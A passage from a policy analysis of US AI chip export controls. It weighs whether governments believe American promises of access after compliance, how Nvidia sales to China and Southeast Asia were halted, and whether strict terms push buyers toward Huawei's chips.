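In the example, compliance raised the chance of access from 50 to 90 percent, but a government will act on that figure only if it believes it. Suppose it thinks Washington will keep its promise with probability q, and that its chance of access otherwise stays at 50 percent. Compliance is then worth q × $80 million, so a $30 million regime is worthwhile only if q is above 37.5 percent. The case in which compliance adds 10 points is equivalent to q = 25 percent.

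Recent history gives governments reason to pick a low number. The United States has dropped both the country tiers and the draft worldwide license rule. It also stopped Nvidia in April 2025 from selling the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, then said in July that it would allow the sales. In December, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, it announced that it would approve the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China.

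A Polish official could reasonably conclude from this that waiting is worthwhile. Poland regained its unrestricted access when the tiers ended, without changing any of its laws, while Malaysia lost its access even though it had adopted its permit rule.

Official approval doesn't guarantee delivery, either. H200 shipments to China stalled in what Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* calls "regulatory limbo". According to the think tank IFP, Nvidia had made 250,000 of the chips for China when it reportedly switched some of that production capacity to newer chips for American customers.

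Sellers can also cut off a country faster than BIS does. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they couldn't ship servers already on order. Nanos and colleagues add that banks have reportedly put loans for related projects on hold. For now, the license requirement may affect these buyers much as a ban would. Even if Malaysia satisfies BIS, it will still have to wait for the companies and banks to regain confidence.

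The threat has to be believable too. A government that expects to get its chips even if it does nothing sees p₀ as high, so it has little to gain from complying. Every sale to a country that hasn't met the conditions raises p₀ for the others. H200 sales to China are probably the most damaging example, because China is the main target of the controls.

The current chip shortage makes it easier for Washington to refuse a country chips. IFP reports that American cloud companies face growing backlogs for Nvidia's newest chips. If Nvidia can sell the 20,000 chips a refused country wanted to a buyer in Texas the next day, it has little reason to lobby against the refusal. If chips become plentiful, Nvidia will lose a sale with each refusal, and foreign governments will expect Washington to give in.

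### Do strict terms push buyers toward China?

Critics of strict controls worry that a country that can't count on American chips will build its data centers around Huawei's. The damage could outlast the controls, because once a country's engineers have written their software for Ascend chips, switching back to Nvidia takes time and money. Every new customer also helps Huawei find and fix bugs. In the bargaining condition, strict terms today would raise A later, which would reduce the exporter's leverage.

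The best evidence for this comes from China, where Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026 as H200 shipments stalled, according to Tom's Hardware. However, the Chinese government has been pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, and it can't do that to buyers in Brazil or Thailand.

Some supporters of tougher enforcement also worry about broad restrictions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that such restrictions create demand for Chinese chips, while looser rules let more chips leak, and that location checks would let BIS approve more sales without losing track of the chips. This argument is plausible where the concern is smuggling, but location checks wouldn't help a country that BIS had refused because of its AI oversight.

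McGuire disagrees, arguing that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. If Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and Chinese developers want all of it, then a buyer's threat to switch to Huawei is mostly a bluff. Each Ascend chip that Huawei exports is also one that Chinese developers can't use, so someone whose main concern is China's own AI progress might not mind if Huawei exported a few hundred thousand.

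The timing of recent events doesn't fit the critics' account well. Malaysia was already considering Huawei's chips in September 2026, two months before the license requirement, even though its companies could still buy H100s freely. It wanted control over national data, and looser American terms might not have changed that. Huawei's overseas rental service opened 11 days after the license requirement, but TechNode reports that the company had announced the timetable in September.

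Still, Malaysia had known since July 2025 that Washington was considering restrictions, so fear of losing access may also have influenced it. A government may want Huawei only as a second supplier alongside Nvidia in case Washington changes its policy again, and a few thousand slower chips would be enough for that.

Over the next few years, strict terms will probably push some government projects and smaller buyers toward Huawei, mainly those that want to run models and care about control over their data. Companies that need tens of thousands of chips to train models are unlikely to switch, because Huawei can't supply many chips and the ones it makes are worst at training. This is fairly good for an exporter that wants to reward AI oversight, since the buyers who can't easily switch are the ones whose training runs most need a regulator. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in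 *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If partners spend that time waiting for audits and licenses, the delay could hurt the exporters more than losing a few sales to Huawei would.
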